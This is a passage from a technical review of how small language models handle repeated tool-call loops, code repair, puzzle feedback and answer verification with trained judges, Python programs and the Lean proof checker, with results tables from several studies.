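A different call isn't necessarily better than a repeated one. In one task, the model had to convert 88 km to miles and save the result. The conversion worked, but the model then tried to save the number with `content=str(54.6806)`, which the harness couldn't parse. With the standard transcript, it wrote this call five times in a row. It did the same with the description, although the call was no longer in the transcript, so it must have made the same mistake again from the task itself. With blocking, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. With the instruction, it tried to read and then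 delete a file that didn't exist. Gumaan picked this task because it had the most repeats, so it isn't typical. A different call could also do more damage than a repeated one, for example if the file to be deleted does exist.

### Fewer loops in models of 8B and more

Chen and colleagues, who tested a much larger model, also found that blocking repeated calls does little to raise the success rate. They define a loop as a repeated call that returns the same result as before, whether or not the call failed. Their 300 test tasks are programming problems turned into series of tool calls, such as counting groups of connected servers on a grid. To save space, the harness replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary.

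Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of these tasks. Blocking exact repeats and returning the earlier result reduced this to 46.7%, but success hardly changed, at 25.3% compared with 25.1%. Summaries that listed every past action, or warned against repeating one, left the loop rate between 52% and 63%.

Training worked much better. The researchers searched the agent's own runs for repeated calls and paired each with the next action that wasn't a repeat. They then trained the model to prefer the second action in each pair, which requires no answer key.

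| Model | Loops, before → after training (%) | Success, before → after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 → 6.1 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 → 12.3 | 45.1 → 52.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 → 12.9 | 37.7 → 44.8 |

Success rates rose only in the two larger models. The 8B model seems to have learned, in part, to stop sooner. At points where it had previously looped, it ended the task with an answer 24.0% of the time after training, up from 3.6% before. It also took about a third as many steps per task, which saves computation even when the answer is wrong.

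Loops and failure tend to occur together. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its runs with loops and 68% of those without. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), which tests a model on a mechanical lockbox puzzle, success was lower in conditions with more loops (a correlation of −0.69). In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a set of scientific tasks with tools, weaker models often got stuck calling similar tools repeatedly. But a model that can't solve a task will probably run out of new things to try, so loops can be a symptom of failure as well as a cause. The two blocking experiments suggest that loops in small models are mostly a symptom.

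### Why code repair can still work

McAndrews also showed small models their failed attempts and error messages, and those models solved more problems. This is compatible with Gumaan's results because the two studies measured different things. In a repair loop, one successful repair raises the score, and repeated failures use up attempts without lowering it. In Verma's experiment, many retries nearly copied the failed program, but the models still solved more problems than they did without retries.

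Four differences in design could also explain why one study found improvement and the other mostly repetition.

| Difference | McAndrews's repair loop | Gumaan's agent | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3B repairer | 0.5B | Partly, up to 1.7B |
| Decoding | sampling | greedy | Only by comparing different studies |
| Prompt | new prompt with the problem, failed code and error | transcript that grows with each action | No |
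| Stopping | as soon as the tests pass | after at most six actions | Yes, in repair loops |

The gain shrank with model size in the SmolLM2 family, from −1.21 nats per token at 135M to −0.71 at 1.7B, mainly because the larger models copied less. A line through all six models would reach zero at about 38B, but that estimate ranges from 20B to 79B depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan rightly doesn't rely on it. Repetition also persisted in McAndrews's 3B model.

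Sampling matters most when the harness deletes the failed attempt, because a model using greedy decoding will then repeat it. If the model samples, deleting the attempt is the same as resampling, which did at least as well as repair in most of the coding experiments. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compared resampling with repair at a temperature of 0.6 on 72 tasks in Python, SQL and shell scripting, giving each model one retry if its first answer failed a visible check.

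| Model | Parameters | One answer | New sample | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith 1.5 | 9B | 37 | 43 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 4B effective | 40 | 45 | 46 |

The numbers are tasks solved, and none of the differences is significant after correcting for multiple tests. The new samples still solved five or six more tasks, whereas greedy decoding would have repeated the failed answers.

Repair doesn't always require sampling, though. Arimbur used greedy decoding for repairs, and all seven models improved, including an 8B one. This suggests that a larger model can change its answer in response to an error message even when it always picks the most likely token. No one has run Gumaan's agent at several temperatures, which would be the simplest way to find out how much greedy decoding contributed to its loops.

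A model might copy a failed program less when a new prompt asks it to repair the program than when the transcript presents the program as one it just wrote. No study covered here has tested the same failure in both formats. A new prompt doesn't remove the problem, since the failed program still hindered the small models that İşcan tested this way.

Copying may also do less harm in code repair than in tool calls. If a program has one wrong line, a good repair keeps the rest, so a model that copies most of the text could still fix the error. A tool call is so short that a copy with one small change may leave the mistake in place.

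Early stopping is the best-tested difference between McAndrews's loop and Gumaan's agent, because McAndrews ran the loop with and without it. But early stopping only protects programs that already pass. It doesn't explain why the model fixed some of the failing ones, so it can't explain why that model may have repeated itself less than Gumaan's agent.

Of the four possible reasons for the loops, greedy decoding and the 0.5B model's limited ability seem the most likely. The deletion results show how strongly greedy decoding favors repetition, and the agent's behavior under blocking shows that it often had no better call to make.

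### Feedback on a sliding puzzle

A puzzle is sometimes a better test than code of whether feedback helps a model plan, because the model can't succeed by fixing a misspelled name. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) uses the 8-puzzle, a 3 × 3 grid with eight numbered tiles and a gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. The models had to write a complete list of moves without running any code, and a program checked each move.

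The researchers gave GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B the same 50 puzzles at a temperature of 1.0. They used three prompts: the bare rules, three examples with worked steps, and three examples that follow a simple search procedure. After a failure, a model got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid board it had reached. There were three versions of these retries:

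- the new board with no feedback
- the board and the reason for the failure, such as an illegal move of tile 1
- the board, the reason and the number of moves in the shortest solution.

GPT-5-Thinking improved the most. With the search examples, it solved 30% of the puzzles at the first attempt and 68% after retries with the fullest feedback. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro both reached their best score, 18%, without any feedback, so extra attempts and saved progress were enough to explain it. Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the 50 puzzles under any condition.

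This fits the idea that a model needs some ability at a task before feedback can help. But it isn't good evidence for a size threshold, since Llama was the only model known to be small and the puzzles were too hard for it even without feedback. Easier puzzles that it could sometimes solve would show whether it can use feedback at all. Even for GPT-5-Thinking, the fullest feedback included a hint that came from a separate solver, not from checking the failed moves. With the worked-step examples, both GPT-5 models did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

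In a final experiment, the program listed the legal moves, and the models only had to choose one at a time, for up to 50 moves. No model solved a single puzzle. Llama-3.1-8B returned to an earlier board in 86% of its runs, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 92% and GPT-5-Thinking in 100%, so looping isn't limited to small models. The setup probably made looping more likely, because each prompt showed the current board and the previous move but none of the earlier boards that the model was supposed to avoid.

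## Checking small models' maths with tools and trained verifiers

Most answers don't come with tests the way benchmark programs do, so checking a small model's maths requires a separate verifier. This can be a trained model, a program that redoes the calculation or a proof checker. The verifier can choose among several sampled solutions or decide whether the model should revise a single solution. Small models benefit much more reliably when the verifier chooses among samples.

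### From eight samples to one answer

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. Eight independent samples are all wrong with probability 0.7⁸ = 5.8%, so at least one is right 94.2% of the time. The user gets that accuracy only if the verifier picks a correct solution whenever there is one.

Now suppose the verifier accepts every right solution but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first solution it accepts. That solution is right with probability

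0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f).

The table multiplies this by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample.

| Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy, 8 samples (%) | Accuracy, 64 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| 5% | 86.1 | 89.6 |
| 20% | 67.5 | 68.2 |
| 50% | 46.1 | 46.2 |
| all | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Extra samples soon stop helping when the verifier is imperfect. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed HumanEval's tests but failed a more thorough set. Some of these models couldn't have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer even with unlimited samples.

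More samples can even do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong solution before the model finds a right one. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right solution and 20% of wrong ones, only 21% of the accepted solutions are right. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for extra samples.

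Untrained small models can be very poor verifiers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted most wrong solutions in Srivastava and colleagues' judging test, and at the rates measured there it would choose a right one among the eight samples 33% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B rejected most solutions, both right and wrong, and would choose a right one about 52% of the time. A strict verifier is useful here because another right solution may follow one it rejects. In a correction loop, however, rejecting a right answer makes the model rewrite it.

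### Correcting and choosing with the same verifier

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies each of the 13B LLaMA-2 and the 7B Gemma, one to judge solutions and another to find the first wrong step and rewrite the solution. The second copy learned from critiques that the model itself had written when given a correct solution as a hint.

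For correction, the model wrote one solution and revised it once if the verifier rejected it. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The 46.0% figure is calculated from the share of revisions that succeeded.

| Verifier | LLaMA-2, 13B (%) | Gemma, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to judge | 37.5 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| The answer key | 46.0 | 47.4 |

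The models' own verifiers added almost nothing, while using GPT-4 as the verifier added 4 to 6 points. But a strong verifier wasn't enough by itself. Without training in revision, Gemma reached only 37.7% even when the answer key was used to identify its wrong solutions. Using a general-purpose model as the verifier can also lower accuracy. With GPT-3.5 in that role, a further-trained LLaMA-2 fell from 42.7% to 31.5%, presumably because GPT-3.5 sent many right solutions back for revision.

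Choosing among several solutions worked better than correcting one, even with the same weak verifiers. Each model wrote ten solutions to a problem, and its fine-tuned copy, acting as the verifier, weighted each solution's vote for the final answer. LLaMA-2's accuracy rose to 44.3%, higher than with corrections guided by GPT-4, and Gemma's rose to 39.5%. This took 4.5 times as long as generating a single answer, while correction took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Zhang and colleagues write that weighted votes beat plain ones but give no figures, so most of the gain may come from the voting rather than the verifier's weights.

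A later survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), similarly finds that correction without an outside signal has mixed and often negative results, while correction with one improved on the baseline in every case it lists. However, some of those cases use the answer key to decide when to stop, which a real user can't do. Training can also help small models judge their own solutions more accurately, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports large improvements.

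### Small models that check answers with Python

A verifier that only writes text can overlook a simple miscalculation. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find x when half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37. The model doubled 37 to 374 instead of 74 and answered 383. The text verifier approved every step, but a Python program solved the equation, found 83 and rejected the answer.

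T1 uses one small model in several roles, with extra trained parameters for each role. The model writes up to 64 solutions. For each solution, it writes four Python programs that test the answer, and it discards the solution if none of them prints "True". It then rates the remaining solutions in text, and T1 picks the answer with the highest total rating. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples for both checks. The table shows accuracy with 64 samples on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

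| Model | Benchmark | One answer (%) | Plain vote (%) | Text verifier (%) | Text verifier and Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360M | MATH500 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | MATH500 | 26.0 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | MATH500 | 27.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | GSM8K | 10.9 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | GSM8K | 44.3 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
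| Llama-3.2, 1B | GSM8K | 50.0 | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

For the two larger models, voting accounts for most of the improvement. Python added 2 to 9 points to the text verifier's scores. When Kang and colleagues replaced the programs with a second round of text checking, the 1B model scored 46.0% on MATH500, so the benefit doesn't come just from checking twice. The programs without any text verifier scored 52.4%, higher than both checks together.

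Kang and colleagues argue that the gain occurs because small models can't store enough arithmetic to check calculations. In a simple test, a 1B model became worse at checking sums as the number of terms grew from 3 to 10, while a 3B model stayed steady. Writing code removed most of the 1B model's difficulty. The paper's formal proof is less convincing because it treats addition as a table of about 2M³ entries for numbers below M, which a model that has learned the rule for addition doesn't need.

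In the example with 3x − 9, the program solved the problem again instead of checking the model's steps. Some of the gain could therefore come from a second method of solving problems, which the model learned from GPT-4o-mini.

The paper's figures imply that the 1B system accepted 18% of wrong solutions on MATH500 without Python and 8% with it. The share of right solutions it accepted also fell slightly, from 78% to 74%. One program rejected a right answer because it compared a decimal with an exact square root.

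The calculation for eight samples predicts that a verifier this good would raise a model's score from 27% to about 70%, but the real system scored 43.8%. The calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard and that the verifier's mistakes are independent. But a 1B model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and a verifier can't choose a correct solution that the model didn't generate.

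### The cost of checking

For each solution, the 1B model wrote an average of 574 tokens for the solution itself, 611 for the Python programs and 4,431 for the text ratings. Eight solutions with both checks took about 45,000 tokens and scored 43.8% on MATH500, while a plain vote over 64 solutions took about 37,000 tokens and scored 45.8%. The checks beat that vote only with 16 solutions, scoring 47.2% using about 90,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues' budget comparison includes the extra computation from adding Python to the text verifier, but not from adding the text verifier to a vote.

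Dropping the text ratings would save nearly 80% of the tokens, and the programs did better without them. Another option is a verifier that reads a solution and returns a score without writing anything. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), scoring 32 solutions this way took 2.0% of the compute used to write them. Picking the highest-scoring solution tended to do worse than voting when there were many samples, but combining scores with votes beat voting alone by up to 5.1%.

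In T1's headline result, a 1B Llama outperforms an 8B one, but the 8B model gave a single answer, while the 1B model gave 64 and checked them. *CoBa* (2026) measures compute more fairly, weighting each token by the size of the model that processes it. If the 8B model's answer is about as long as one of the 1B model's, then 64 solutions with Python programs take roughly 16 times as much compute as that answer by this measure. The smaller model still needs much less memory, which may matter more on a phone.

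### A 1B model with a 72B judge

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested models from 0.5B to 72B with trained verifiers from 1.5B to 72B. Most budgets were between 4 and 256 samples. The verifier either chose among finished solutions or guided a search by scoring each step, so that the model continued only from the best ones. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with the best combination of method and verifier for each model in the last column. The researchers seem to have chosen these combinations using the test problems, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

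| Model | Parameters | One answer (%) | Plain vote (%) | With verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The small models gained far more than the large one, and the verifier added much more than voting did. Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4% with one answer per problem. The 1B model beat it only after Liu and colleagues raised the number of samples to 512, when it scored 72.2%. That lead is four problems out of 500, which could be chance. The 1B model solved three of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the 405B model solved seven.

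The title also leaves out the verifier. In another table, the 7B Qwen scores 88.0% with a 7B verifier and 91.0% with a 72B one. The 91.0% matches the score above, so the main results probably rely on the 72B verifier. A 32B model also extracted the 1B model's answers, because some of them weren't in the required format. If the 1B Llama used the 72B verifier too, the system that beat the 405B model had about 105B parameters in total.

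The verifier also affects the compute comparison. Liu and colleagues report that the 3B Llama used 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations to produce its answers and the 405B model used 4.25 × 10¹⁷, without saying whether the first figure includes the verifier. If it doesn't, a 7B verifier that reads everything the 3B model writes would bring the smaller model's total to 2.4 times the 405B model's, and a 72B verifier would bring it to 18 times.

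The paper claims a larger saving when it includes training, since training the 3B model took about 225 times less compute than training the 405B model. But this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the verifier. Counting a 72B Qwen2.5 model trained on 18 trillion tokens would reduce the saving to a factor of about five.

The gain can disappear with a weaker verifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, search guided by some 7B and 8B verifiers did worse than a plain vote. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 7B verifier consistently beat a 1.5B one, but a plain vote beat both on the hardest problem set.

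### Small models with a proof checker

A proof checker avoids the ceiling because it doesn't accept wrong proofs. Lean, the most widely used in this research, is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to write Lean proofs. Within 32 attempts, it proved 86.1% of the statements in MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems. DeepSeek's 671B prover proved 82.4% with the same number of attempts.

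In most tasks, a score for 32 attempts overstates what a user gets, because someone still has to find the right answer among them. Here Lean can identify a correct proof by checking each attempt, without a second language model. This makes the 4B result a stronger case for small models than the 1B result on MATH500. But larger models helped with the training. A 32B prover wrote the initial proofs, and models of up to 235B wrote easier versions of problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Every prover tested also lost accuracy on altered versions of the MiniF2F problems, so the original scores may overstate how well these models handle new problems.

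Lean's error messages can also guide corrections. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), every model tested did better by revising a proof than by making repeated independent attempts. Revision did not have this advantage in most of the experiments on code repair with small models. But the test used only 50 problems from each of two sets, and the models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so it is weak evidence about how a 4B model would use the messages.

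Checking proofs can be slow, so Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained neural networks to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. The networks were right 87.8% of the time and processed 3.5 proofs per second, about four times as many as Lean did with 64 parallel workers. Using these predictions alongside real checks cut the time per step in a prover's training by about 31%, and the prover solved nearly as many MiniF2F problems at the first attempt (62.2% against 62.4%). Using such a predictor as the only check on a finished proof would again let some incorrect proofs through.

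### Tasks without a cheap check

Even Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question, so a model may prove a mistranslated statement. Leang and colleagues had a model translate the formal statements back into English and discarded those that didn't match the original question, so this part of the check again depends on a language model's judgment.

Python has narrower limits than Lean. In T1, using Python lowered the 1B model's scores on geometry and on the hardest problems in MATH500, where writing a correct test may be as difficult as solving the problem. For questions about health, economics and history, Kang and colleagues replaced Python with a Wikipedia search and had the small model compare each solution with three documents. The results were less stable than in maths. Having GPT-4o write the documents improved them but made the system depend on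 a large model again.

Running a program can't check the answers to common-sense questions. Apart from the answer key, the only strong verifier Zhang and colleagues had for them was GPT-4, which raised Gemma's score on CommonsenseQA from 67.2% to 75.0%. A user without a larger model can still sample several answers and choose the most common, because the answers are short enough to count. For a summary, an essay or a piece of advice, software can't count matching answers or run a test, so the user has to read the outputs or pay for a stronger judge.
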